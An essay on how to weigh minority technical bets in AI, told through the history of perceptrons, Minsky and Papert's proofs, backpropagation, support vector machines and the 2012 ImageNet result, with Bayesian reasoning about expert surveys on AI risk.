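# Minority technical bets in AI and how much weight to give them

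## What a minority technical bet is

A minority technical bet is a claim that most relevant experts reject but on which its holders stake effort or reputation. The claim may be about which technical approach will work or about what that approach will lead to. AI research has produced many such bets. Neural networks began as one and became the dominant approach in the field, while other ideas with equally confident backers failed.

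A neural network is a program made of many simple, connected units. Each unit's value depends on the values of the units feeding into it and on the strengths of the connections. Those strengths are numbers called parameters, and the largest models have trillions of them. An algorithm sets them during training, rather than an engineer by hand. It repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from what it should be, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Geoffrey Hinton, who spent a career on such networks, stresses in *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024) that people write the program that makes the network learn, but the finished system takes its structure from data.

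For a long time most AI researchers thought neural networks were a dead end. Hinton recalled at a press conference that they told him networks would never learn anything as complicated as understanding natural language (University of Toronto, *In his words*, 2024). *Communications of the ACM* describes the field's earlier attitude as skepticism "if not outright derision". The critics believed instead that knowledge has to be innate or come from learning symbolic rules, and by Hinton's account they kept neural network papers out of their journals. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks.

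A colleague in 1985 could not have told from Hinton's manner which of his bets to believe, because he had made two with much the same confidence. The other bet was on the Boltzmann machine, a neural network that learns by a method taken from statistical physics, which he had devised with Terry Sejnowski. The two found the algorithm so elegant that they were convinced the brain had to work that way. They thought it might win them the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine, and agreed to split the money if only one of them got it. Neuroscientists have not adopted the Boltzmann machine as their account of the brain, though it did help win a Nobel Prize in Physics for its part in machine learning. Hinton says that most ideas of this kind turn out to be wrong.

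### Facts, values, questions and tastes

A contrarian, as the term is used here, is someone who disagrees with the relevant experts about the facts. The restriction to facts follows Luke Muehlhauser's *Is my view contrarian?* (2014). Muehlhauser, who then ran an institute concerned with risks from advanced AI, asked whether he was a contrarian because of his commitment to effective altruism, the project of doing as much good as possible with given resources. He decided that the commitment was mostly an unusual value, not an unusual model of the world. The same distinction applies in engineering. Someone who would prefer small, legible programs even if large networks did every job better has an unusual preference, while someone who expects the small programs to do the job better has made a technical bet, because that expectation could turn out to be wrong.

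Asking an unusual question is also different from giving an unusual answer. *Prefer Contrarian Questions* (Hanson, 2014) advises people with a contrarian streak to study unusual topics but stay conventional about the answers. Robin Hanson, an economist, argues that academics crowd around recently published topics and prefer those that let them show off difficult methods, so important topics can easily be neglected. Someone who says that an important topic is neglected is therefore less likely to be wrong than someone who disputes what experts have concluded about a topic they do study. Hanson's own example was the social effects of brain emulations, software copies of human brains. Almost nobody else worked on the subject, and he tried to approach it with standard assumptions. Muehlhauser thought the long-run effect of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the range of human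 abilities) would most likely be extremely bad, and he wondered in a footnote whether that was a contrarian view or just a serious attempt at a contrarian question.

Some people dissent because they enjoy disagreeing. Scott Alexander (2010) argues in *Intellectual Hipsters and Meta-Contrarianism* that when one side's arguments are obvious and the other's are subtle, people can look intelligent by taking the subtle side, whether or not it is right. Still cleverer people then set themselves apart from the first group by returning to the obvious side. This only works where the truth is hard to establish, and a technical dispute that no experiment has yet settled fits that condition rather well. Hanson, in *What does it mean to be a contrarian?*, counts himself among those who are especially eager to find conventional wisdom wrong, and warns that such people are likely to overestimate how often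 it is. Alexander is explicit that a position's role in this kind of signalling has no bearing on its truth. But a habitual dissenter's dissent carries less information than dissent from someone who normally agrees with colleagues.

### Conviction and credence

Credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, while conviction is the willingness to keep working on an idea despite rejection. People tend to confuse the two because anyone who persists through years of ridicule looks certain, and some, like Hinton, are. But a researcher who gives an idea a 20% chance of working can reasonably spend six years on it if success would be worth more than five times what safer work would have yielded in that time.

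Paul Christiano made a real bet at even lower odds. *Returning to ARC* (2026) explains why he returned to lead the Alignment Research Center, which works on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. The center wants to explain how trained networks produce their behaviour, then use the explanations to predict what the networks will do in new situations. Christiano splits this into two bets. He thinks it very likely that good explanations exist for everything a computation does, but he gives less than even odds that finding them for neural networks is tractable. Overall, he gives the center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He took the job because he thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of AI taking control from humans, and because, if the approach fails, there is a significant chance of finding that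 out within a year.

The center's director agrees that it will probably miss those goals, so any real dispute must be about whether the chance of success is 10% or 1%, or about what success would be worth. Similarly, Hinton's advice to young researchers who have an unpopular idea, "don't give up on it until you've figured out why it's wrong", is about conviction. He doesn't say the idea is likely to be right, and he immediately adds that they will usually be wrong.

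### Which experts count

The hardest part of the definition to apply is "most relevant experts". Muehlhauser describes three stages that someone with an unpopular view faces. The first is to work out whether the view is contrarian at all, which requires finding the relevant experts and their consensus. The second is to decide when there is enough reason to think the view is correct anyway. The third, if the view does seem correct, is to give others good reasons to accept it, or at least to examine it at length. He addressed only the first stage, and found it difficult.

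Muehlhauser's opening example is atheism. By the figure he uses, about 2% of people are atheists. Atheism is also a minority view among scholars who specialise in arguments about the existence of God, but he points out that nearly all of these scholars believed in God before they knew the arguments, because unbelievers seldom devote careers to the subject. Their consensus therefore reflects who entered the field more than how the arguments affected them. But 72.8% of philosophers are atheists. One can argue that philosophers and physicists are the better reference group, though Muehlhauser concedes that the choice is getting rather ad hoc.

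The same thing happens with AI. A survey of the hundred most cited AI authors suggested to Muehlhauser that he was somewhat more pessimistic than they were. But he had the impression that they knew current methods well and mostly hadn't thought or read much about long-term effects. The people who had read about those effects were not a representative group either, since anyone who thought AGI was far off would probably be working on something else. A commenter on the essay argued that people who find the danger implausible don't spend careers on arguments about it, so most specialists in AI risk will have been believers from the start. Another replied that children pick up religion at home before they have heard any argument, and that nothing comparable happens with AI risk, though a third commenter mentioned the *Terminator* films.

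Whether a view is in the minority can depend heavily on which group is surveyed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the question to people attending an event on the topic at Harvard, and their median before it began was around 50%. An estimate of 30% is therefore well above the researchers' median but well below the audience's. Selection probably explains much of this gap, though the wording also differed somewhat and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.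 The researchers' mean is higher than their median because a minority of them gave numbers far above 5%, so even a correctly chosen majority includes a range of opinion.

Restricting the poll to experts who know the arguments could over-represent people who were worried before they learned them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, and that those least familiar with them were also the least worried about catastrophe. Pessimists can read this as a sign that learning the arguments makes people worry, but it is equally consistent with worried people being more likely to read the arguments.

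People who know the arguments on a question are not necessarily good at predicting the answer. Muehlhauser borrows the phrase "scholastic experts" for people who know the arguments and evidence but have no proven record of getting such questions right. He included himself and the other leading thinkers on AGI's effects in this group. As far as he knew, they had no special record on long-term AI outcomes or even on short-term technology and geopolitics, and none was a superforecaster, a person selected for proven accuracy in forecasting tournaments. He wished that someone would have superforecasters work on long-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute has since polled them alongside AI experts in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Asked whether AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, the median expert said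 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, against 35% for the general public. When groups chosen in such different ways give such similar answers, it matters less which one is called the experts. Still, a record on questions that resolve in a year or two is indirect evidence of skill at questions that resolve in 2050.

Polls of expert opinion can also shift quickly. Muehlhauser cites two polls taken two years apart at conferences on the foundations of quantum physics, both asking when a useful quantum computer would exist. In the first, 42% chose 10 to 25 years and nobody chose 50 to 100. In the second, 22% chose 10 to 25 years and 21% chose 50 to 100.

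Muehlhauser considered getting round the difficulty by asking what a broad coalition of generally trustworthy people would believe if they had one's own evidence and were trying to be accurate, an approach adapted from Nick Beckstead. That leaves open who is trustworthy and how to know what they would think. In practice, he compares his view with that of experts if there is a fairly obvious and trustworthy group of them. If there is none, he gives up on deciding whether the view is contrarian and moves to the second stage with a good deal of uncertainty. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested to him that the definition matters less than certain patterns. A person should worry if people who have studied a question more, and who generally seem to think in a similar way, disagree. Disagreement from specialists in a dysfunctional field with a bad record should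 be less worrying.

### What a dissenter's view is worth at the outset

Hanson's *Contrarian Excuses* states the usual starting point, that "on average, contrarian views are less accurate than standard views." He thinks honest contrarians should admit this and accept that outsiders will give their view a lower probability than the standard one, though perhaps still high enough to justify a closer look. To argue for a higher probability, he thinks they should point to outside indicators that tend to go with contrarians being right. Hanson offered no tally to support the claim, which averages over all contrarian views, including ones as different as those on neural networks and perpetual motion. It is therefore an estimate to start from before knowing the particulars of a view.

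Hanson also listed the excuses that contrarians prefer. Some point out that people laughed at Galileo too. Others say that the experts are biased, though contrarians have biases too. Some contrarians say they have written far more on the subject than their critics have, and others that few people who study the view closely reject it. This last excuse exploits the relevant-expert problem, because a contrarian who gets to decide which critics are qualified can nearly always outnumber them. Hanson replies that people who want outsiders to believe them do not get to choose the outsiders' standards. That seems right, but it does not tell outsiders which experts to start from.

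Bayes' rule makes the structure of the problem plain. In its odds form it reads

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the prior odds are the odds on a claim before some piece of evidence, the posterior odds are the odds after it, and the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A claim with a 5% chance has odds of 1 to 19, and evidence four times as probable if it is true raises them to 4 to 19, or about 17%.

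Hanson's outside indicators have a likelihood ratio above one, but conviction may well not. If people whose bets fail are as likely to show conviction as people whose bets come true, its likelihood ratio is one and it doesn't change the odds.

The prior odds are easy to forget. Hinton joked that for some days after learning he had won the Nobel Prize in Physics, he suspected he was dreaming. He put the chance that someone who was really a psychologist would win the prize at one in two million, and the chance of winning it in one of his dreams at one in two, so a dream was a million times more likely. But the million is only the likelihood ratio. If the prior odds of being in a dream that stays coherent for days are one to a billion, the posterior odds are still a thousand to one that he was awake. Someone who backs a dissenter for resembling Hinton, without asking how rare successful dissenters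 are, also ignores the prior odds.

People disagree even about the prior for AI risk. Given the same evidence, with its likelihood ratio of four, an outsider who starts from the median AI researcher's 5% ends at about 17%, while one who starts from the Harvard audience's 50% ends at 80%.

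## Perceptrons: a correct proof and a wrong conclusion

A valid proof that an approach cannot work is the strongest evidence critics of a minority bet can offer. Its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is zero, so it reduces any prior odds to zero, but only if the proof covers the approach the dissenters are betting on. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about the limits of a simple kind of neural network. The theorems were correct, but many AI researchers wrongly concluded from them that neural networks in general were a dead end.

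### Rosenblatt's machine

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, proposed in *The Perceptron* (1958) that a nervous system might store what it learns as changes in its connections rather than as images of what it has seen. The wiring could be largely random at the start. He called a hypothetical system of this kind a perceptron.

In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, the sociologist of science Olazaran (1991) describes the machine that followed, the room-sized Mark 1. It had a "retina" of 400 light sensors in a 20 × 20 grid. Fixed, randomly laid wires connected the sensors to 512 association units. Each unit could take up to 40 wires and fired when the sum of its inputs reached a threshold. The association units fed eight response units, which gave the machine's answer. Only the connections to the response units could change, and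 each was a motor-driven variable resistor.

A response unit receives inputs v₁ to vₙ, each 0 or 1, and multiplies each by the strength, or weight, of its connection. With a threshold t, it fires if

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ > t

To train it, someone shows the machine a pattern and compares its answer with the right one. If the answer is right, nothing changes. If the unit stayed silent when it should have fired, the weights on all the active inputs go up by a small fixed amount, and if it fired when it should have stayed silent, they go down by the same amount. Weights on inactive inputs stay as they are. In symbols,

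change in wᵢ = η × (correct output − actual output) × vᵢ

where η is the size of the step. The same rule can adjust the threshold, treated as a weight on an input that is always on.

Rosenblatt proved that if some setting of the weights classifies every pattern correctly, this procedure will reach such a setting in a finite number of steps from any starting point, provided that each pattern keeps coming up. This is the perceptron convergence theorem, and Minsky later said that at first he hadn't believed it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a suitable setting exists for any particular task.

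In July 1958 the Office of Naval Research, which funded the perceptron project, presented it to the press in Washington. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine that could "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Reporters had seen only a simulation that learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of a field, and got 97 out of 100 right. As Olazaran points out, it had not learned to recognise squares. The perceptron grouped pictures by how much they overlapped on the retina, so it could not have told squares from triangles if both had appeared at random on either side.

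Rosenblatt complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but he was partly to blame. The *Times* also attributed to him the forecast that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and in 1959 he described the machine as "capable of having original ideas". He was more careful about its limits in the technical paper. A perceptron could learn to respond to definite objects, but it struggled when the answer depended on a relation between them, such as naming the object to the left of the square. Such tasks seemed to require a system "more advanced in principle".

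### What one unit cannot do

The simplest task that a single threshold unit cannot do is exclusive-or, which means firing when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t could do it. With both inputs off, the sum is 0 and the unit must not fire, so t is at least 0. With only the first input on, it must fire, so w₁ is greater than t, and by the same reasoning so is w₂. Then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, which is at least t because t is not negative. The unit therefore also fires when both inputs are on, which contradicts the assumption that it computes exclusive-or. No weights and threshold work, so training cannot find them.

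Adding one hidden unit between the inputs and the output removes the limit. Each input connects to the output unit with a weight of 1, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5. The hidden unit fires only when both inputs are on (weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5), and it connects to the output unit with a weight of −2.

| Inputs | Hidden unit | Sum at output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
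| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

This was already known in 1969. In 1961, a review by J. K. Hawkins had used exclusive-or to illustrate both the limit and the remedy. *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks* (Liu, 2024) cites a 1943 paper in which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proved that networks of threshold units without loops can compute any Boolean function, meaning any rule that turns a set of on-off inputs into an on-off output. So the story that exclusive-or defeated neural networks cannot be right.

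It did not even defeat Rosenblatt's full machine, because an association unit could do the hidden unit's job if its random wires reached the right two sensors. To show a serious limit, Minsky and Papert needed an argument that accounted for the association units too.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Papert let each association unit compute any function of the sensors it was connected to, and limited only the number of those sensors. The order of a task is the smallest number k for which some perceptron can do the task with each association unit connected to at most k sensors. Without a limit, one unit could be connected to the whole retina and do the entire task by itself, and the machine would no longer be combining simple local observations.

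Parity is the task of telling whether the number of active sensors is odd. With two sensors it is the same as exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert proved that with n sensors its order is n, so at least one association unit must be connected to every sensor. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a university course chapter, illustrates the reason with four sensors, and the argument works for any number. If an association unit is not connected to some sensor, switching that sensor turns every odd pattern into an even one without affecting the unit, so the unit fires for exactly as many odd patterns as even ones. If this is true of every association unit, the response unit's weighted sum has the same total over all the odd patterns as over all the even ones, whatever the weights. But a machine that computes parity needs a sum above the threshold for every odd pattern and for no even pattern. Since there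 are equally many of each, the odd total would have to be larger. On the Mark 1, some unit would have needed connections to all 400 sensors in the retina, ten times as many as the design allowed.

Their other famous result concerned connectedness, or whether the active sensors form a single object. Detecting it on a 100 × 100 retina would require each association unit to take input from many hundreds of points. For units that cover only a small round patch, the proof is the exclusive-or argument again. A long figure in two pieces can be drawn so that a change at the left end joins them, a change at the right end also joins them, and both changes together leave two pieces. If no unit covers both ends, each change adds its own fixed amount to the sum. Either amount alone has to lift the sum over the threshold, so both together lift it too, and the machine wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

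Minsky and Papert also pointed out that an ordinary computer program can solve both problems easily, with very little memory. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied that people are no better than perceptrons at these tasks. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. This is a reasonable defence of the perceptron as a model of perception, at least for parity. It works less well for connectedness, because people constantly tell figures from their backgrounds, and Rosenblatt had listed this problem in 1962 among the most baffling obstacles to progress.

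The book was more than an attack on perceptrons. Papert (1988) maintains in *One AI or Many?* that more than half of it reports surprising things they can do. For instance, they can use only local observations to compute the number of separate objects in a picture minus the number of holes, though they cannot determine connectedness this way.

Minsky and Papert proved nothing about networks with several layers of adjustable connections. They wrote of "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", said that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important research problem, and allowed that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem. That was a fair way to state a conjecture, but readers who knew the theorems only by reputation could easily give the conjecture as much authority as the theorems.

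### The popular story and the dates

In the popular account, *Perceptrons* ended neural network research for more than a decade. The chapter *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* gives roughly this account, saying that the book "nearly killed" the field, that military funders moved to symbolic AI (which represents knowledge as symbols and manipulates them by explicit rules), and that departments stopped hiring. But it also grants that the downturn had several causes. Papert retells the story as a fairy tale in which he and Minsky are the huntsmen sent to kill Snow White.

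The dates don't fit, because by Olazaran's account two of the three main American groups had left the field about three years before the book appeared. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had devised a training rule for a single layer in 1960, then spent years looking for one that would work with several layers. Widrow told Olazaran, in essence, that they tried repeatedly and never succeeded. The single-layer rule worked very well in antennas that adapted to suppress jamming, and by about 1966 the group had turned to applications of that kind. Engineers later built the rule into modems and telephone echo cancellers.

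The group at the Stanford Research Institute ran into the same problem. Nils Nilsson, one of its members, wrote in 1965 that no efficient rules existed for training all the layers of a network. The group was also running out of money. It hired a former student of Minsky's to teach its members the programming language of symbolic AI, and turned to building a mobile robot called Shakey.

Minsky was making his arguments before the book appeared, however, so they may have contributed to these departures even if the book could not have. He and Rosenblatt quarrelled at conferences from the late 1950s, and he had already made the point about figures with two separate parts in a 1961 article. The researchers Olazaran interviewed confirmed that the criticism had an effect by the mid-1960s. Money was part of the motive for it. Minsky recalled that people were seeking funds for bigger machines that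 "didn't seem to be going anywhere", and Papert conceded that there was "some hostility" behind the research.

Rosenblatt carried on and planned a perceptron called Tobermory that would see, hear and speak. He needed far more money than the Office of Naval Research usually gave, and the Advanced Research Projects Agency, the military funder that could have supplied it, had chosen symbolic AI. Marvin Denicoff, a Navy research official, remembered that Rosenblatt was failing to attract more money well before 1969. A colleague at Cornell blamed a later rule that military research must serve a military need, and neither of them blamed the book. Marshall Yovits, who had funded the early perceptron work, doubted that a large machine would have achieved much with the hardware of the time.

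Olazaran concludes that nothing in Minsky and Papert's study compelled researchers to give up on neural networks, and that its reputation as a refutation resulted from how the dispute ended rather than causing that outcome. That seems right about the step from one layer to several, but the lack of a training method was a real technical obstacle, regardless of how the two sides argued or divided the funding. The interviews call for some caution because most date from 1989, when neural networks were back in fashion and Widrow was again a leading figure in the field. He had some reason to play down the book, which he called largely irrelevant to the more complex networks his group was studying. Nilsson's remark about training, however, dates from 1965, before that revival.

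### A test for impossibility arguments

Anyone weighing an impossibility argument should ask whether its assumptions cover the versions researchers will try next. The parity theorem assumes that the network has only one layer of adjustable connections and that each association unit is connected to only part of the input. Rosenblatt, Widrow and the Stanford Research Institute group had all tried to go beyond one adjustable layer before the book came out, so an outsider in 1969 could have learned from their work what the next version might be.

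Suppose this outsider gave multilayer networks a 20% chance of becoming useful. The parity theorem is true whether they succeed or fail, so its likelihood ratio for that claim is one and the estimate should stay at 20%. The years of failed attempts to train them should lower it, because failure was more likely if no good method existed. If researchers had an even chance of finding a good method in that time if one existed, the odds halve from 1:4 to 1:8, a probability of about 11%.

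A result that does not rule out the next version of a system may still indicate how much training that version would need. Papert describes an experiment from the 1980s in which a multilayer network took 2,232 training steps to learn exclusive-or. He thought the useful question was which tasks such a machine would learn faster and which more slowly. The amount of training was also the issue in a later argument that one system trained from raw input to final output would need too many examples.

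Dissenters can abuse the test by always promising another version. Denicoff had heard many researchers insist that one more year and one more million dollars would have been enough. It is fair to ask dissenters which assumption the next version drops and what obstacles remain. Rosenblatt could answer that, having published a list of open problems in 1962 that included finding an efficient way to train the earlier connections. He had not solved that problem when he died in a sailing accident in 1971, fifteen years before backpropagation, a method for training every layer, became widely known.

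## Neural networks from 1986 to 2012: what it means to be proved right

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published in *Nature* the kind of training method that Rosenblatt had lacked. In 2012 a network trained this way won the main contest in image recognition, and computer vision researchers soon switched to neural networks. People usually call this a vindication, meaning a later judgment that a minority bet was right. A vindication is full if the reasons behind the bet also held, and partial if only the main claim came true. The difference matters when deciding whether to trust the same people about something else, because someone who was right for the wrong reasons has shown less judgment than the result suggests.

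### Backpropagation on a two-layer network

Backpropagation calculates how much a small change in each weight would change the network's error. The smallest useful example has one input x, one hidden unit and one output unit, joined by two adjustable weights, w and u. The hidden unit passes wx through a smooth S-shaped curve to give h = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), and the output is y = uh. If the right answer is t, the error is E = ½(y − t)². Suppose x = 1, t = 1, w = 0 and u = 0.4.

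1. Run the network forward. The hidden unit gives h = 0.5, and the output is y = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.
2. Compare the output with the right answer: y − t = −0.8.
3. Find the slope of the error with respect to the output weight u. It is (y − t) × h = −0.4.
4. Carry the error back through the output weight. The slope with respect to h is (y − t) × u = −0.32. The S-curve has a slope of h(1 − h) = 0.25 at this point, so the slope with respect to w is −0.32 × 0.25 × x = −0.08.
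5. Move each weight a little way against its slope. With a step size of 0.5, u rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and w from 0 to 0.04.

On the next run the output is about 0.31 instead of 0.2, closer to 1. In a larger network, a hidden unit that feeds several others adds up the error signals coming back from them, and each further layer repeats step 4. A backward pass takes roughly as much computation as a forward pass, however many weights there are. The method would not have worked with Rosenblatt's units, because the output of a hard threshold is flat, with zero slope, everywhere except at the jump, so step 4 would send back no error signal.

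The calculation is the chain rule from calculus, and Communications of the ACM notes that others, among them Paul Werbos, had found it earlier. The 1986 paper refuted Minsky and Papert's guess that extending perceptrons to several layers would be sterile, by giving a practical way to train the extra layers. But the method has no counterpart to the perceptron convergence theorem. Each step reduces the error, and training can end in a local minimum, a setting that is better than its neighbours but not the best available.

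Backpropagation at first worked poorly on networks with many layers, which should have given the most impressive results. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described the contest-winning network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), and in a prologue to a later reprint they concede that backpropagation fell short of its advocates' very high expectations in the 1980s. Many researchers concluded that training a deep network from random starting weights was too difficult.

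### A working product in a sceptical field

The best evidence against that conclusion came from Bell Labs, where Yann LeCun and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits. *Between the Booms*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM, traces the work from the mid-1980s, when the US Postal Service supplied training data to help automate the reading of ZIP codes. After field trials, NCR built the digit reader into its commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996.

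LeCun's design was a convolutional network, in which each unit looks at a small patch of the image. Units in an ordinary network each have their own weights, but here all the units in a "feature plane" share the same weights, so they detect the same feature wherever it occurs. In the version in LeCun's lecture slides, the input is a 32 × 32 image and the first layer has six planes of 28 × 28 units, each unit looking at a 5 × 5 patch. Those 4,704 units have 117,600 connections, but because of the sharing they need only 6 × 25 = 150 different weights (plus a threshold for each plane). Other layers shrink the planes so that small shifts in the image matter less. Backpropagation trains all the layers together.

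A sceptic could accept all this and still doubt that the method would work on much harder problems, because there are only ten digits and the images are small. Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher and one of the sceptics, recalls in Communications of the ACM that his field regarded MNIST, the standard digit collection, as a "toy dataset". By then there was an inside joke that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chances at NIPS, the Neural Information Processing Systems conference, founded in 1987.

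How small a minority neural network researchers were depends on whom they are compared with. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons spike back*, searched a large index of academic papers for terms typical of neural networks and of symbolic AI, and compared how many papers from each group other researchers cited. Neural networks were clearly ahead from the mid-1990s. But the search included any paper that mentioned an artificial neural network, even if it only applied one to an engineering problem. Most of the people who rejected neural networks in 2005 worked in machine learning and computer vision, not symbolic AI, and preferred another way of learning from data.

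### Why convex methods won

That other way was the support vector machine, or SVM. Given examples of two classes, it looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. In its basic form it picks weights w and an offset b to minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b))

where xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is +1 or −1 according to its class, and C sets how heavily to penalise examples that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side. A mathematical device called a kernel lets the same procedure draw curved boundaries.

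This expression is convex, or bowl-shaped, so it has no local minimum other than the best one. Training an SVM twice on the same data with the same settings therefore gives the same result, whereas a neural network can reach different solutions from different random starting weights. SVMs also did well on a few thousand examples, which was all that most researchers had. Someone choosing a method for such a problem in 2000 had good reasons to pick the SVM.

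Some of its supporters treated these reasons as dogma. A French pioneer of deep learning told Cardon and colleagues that for years the only reply to papers on neural networks was that the method wasn't convex and was just a knack. But convexity guarantees only that the search can find the best weights for the features and kernel somebody has chosen, and those weights may still fail to recognise a cat. The perceptron convergence theorem had the same limitation.

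In a 2007 talk titled "Who is Afraid of Non-Convex Loss Functions?", LeCun argued that when experiments keep showing something that theory can't guarantee, the theory needs to change. He acknowledged that he had little theory to offer in its place. In a talk at NASA, LeCun (2010) listed saddle points, flat spots and other defects of the error surface, and said that backpropagation works well on highly structured networks "for reasons that are not well understood theoretically".

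LeCun's other answer was weaker. A vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that when LeCun presented a network with ten layers, listeners would ask what was new, since it did no better than the previous one, and he would reply that there wasn't enough data. He was right, though the reply sounds like Rosenblatt's generation asking for one more year and one more million dollars. Unlike people who make the usual excuse, he named what was missing, so others could supply it and see what happened.

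### How the minority kept going

A handful of groups kept working on neural networks: Hinton's in Toronto, LeCun's at New York University, Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber's in Lugano. Their members had university posts, trained students and tested their methods on the same public datasets as everyone else. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds researchers at different universities to work together, brought several of them into one programme. In their 2015 review in *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton credit the CIFAR group with reviving interest in deep networks around 2006. Schmidhuber disputes that in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*. He points out that the three refer only to their own laboratories, and that many researchers had used deep networks of an older type for decades. CIFAR probably matters more to the history of the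 group it funded than to the survival of neural networks.

The groups also disagreed with each other. LeCun called Hinton's Boltzmann machines a beautifully simple idea that doesn't scale well (FastML, *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, 2014), and Bengio's group had its own preferred methods. The disagreement was useful because it meant the minority did not stake everything on one version of its bet.

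Students carried the methods into companies, which had more data than universities and cared less about convexity. *Between the Booms* reports that Hinton started a summer project on speech recognition at Microsoft in 2009. Within months, he and two graduate students had matched a system that one of the world's largest companies had spent more than a decade building. Another of his students took the approach to Google, which soon put it on Android phones.

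Stories of rejection are common in this history, and many come from the winners. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog, in *The Missing Interdiscipline*, warn that popular histories by machine learning practitioners rely on personal anecdotes and can spread false claims. In one well-attested case, Krizhevsky and colleagues write in their prologue that the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators in 2012. The stated reason was that a system based on neural networks could not teach anyone how to build machine vision. Hinton, one of Krizhevsky's coauthors, was an ally of LeCun's, so this is one side's account of the reviews, but the objection makes sense for people who thought their field's purpose was to understand vision well enough to build it by hand.

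In the same year as the rejection, LeCun's group presented a system that labelled the contents of an image in under a second, described in *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers* (Farabet, Couprie and colleagues, 2012). They presented it at a machine learning conference, where reviewers were less attached to hand-designed vision methods.

### The 2012 ImageNet result

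Malik had told Hinton that he would need results on the real-world datasets vision researchers used to convince people like him. Fei-Fei Li's group had built one such dataset, ImageNet, by collecting millions of photographs from the web and paying thousands of people online to label them. The annual ImageNet contest used 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million images for training, 50,000 for validation and 150,000 for the final test. Systems could make five guesses per image, and the main score was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

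The network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered, now known as AlexNet, was similar in design to LeCun's digit reader. It had five convolutional layers, three ordinary ones and 60 million parameters. It was too big for one graphics card, so they split it across two, and training took five to six days. Several newer techniques helped. The team replaced the S-shaped curve with max(0, x), whose slope does not fade for large inputs, and in a test on a smaller network this made training six times faster. To stop the network from memorising its training images, they randomly cropped and mirrored the images and used dropout, which switched off a random half of the units in two of the layers on each training step.

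Their entry had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features. It averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger set of ImageNet pictures. A single network trained only on the contest data had an error rate of 18.2% on the validation images, so averaging and extra data account for about three points of the eleven-point gap.

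The researchers who heard the result at a workshop in October 2012 were impressed, but Malik reports that they asked whether the success would extend to finding objects within a picture, whether other groups could repeat it, and what guaranteed that training would find a good minimum. Sceptics and believers both went back to their laboratories to check. Within a year or two, another group had adapted the network to set a new standard in object detection, using older vision techniques to propose where to look. Others got the training to work reliably in many settings. Nobody had answered the theoretical question about minima, but by then few people in the field thought the answer would change what they should do.

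Memories of the event are already unreliable. A vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that the best previous systems had error rates of 27.03%, 27.18% and 27.68%, and that the network reached 17%. None of these figures matches the contest scores in the paper. The researcher also said that Li asked LeCun whether the models were fundamentally different from those he invented in the 1980s, and that LeCun replied that they were exactly the same. LeCun's reported answer fits the network's design quite well, although the new training techniques mattered too.

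### Which parts of the bet came true

The minority's central claim was that features learned from data would beat features designed by people. LeCun had made this claim in writing well before the contest. In his slides in *Deep Learning*, LeCun (2008) describes a vision system with several stages of features and adds, "We can't build the second layer features by hand!" An engineer can guess that edges are worth detecting, but it is much harder to guess which combinations of edges will be useful one or two stages later.

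The contest alone does not prove that the learned features caused the win, because the network also differed from its rivals in other ways. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested the features more directly. They took a network trained on ImageNet, kept its features fixed, and retrained only the final classifier on other image collections. It beat the best published results on two of these, Caltech-101 and Caltech-256, so the features themselves were good, even for pictures they had not been trained on. This part of the bet was fully vindicated, except that people still designed the network, and its patches and shared weights encode what Krizhevsky and colleagues call "strong and mostly correct assumptions about the nature of images".

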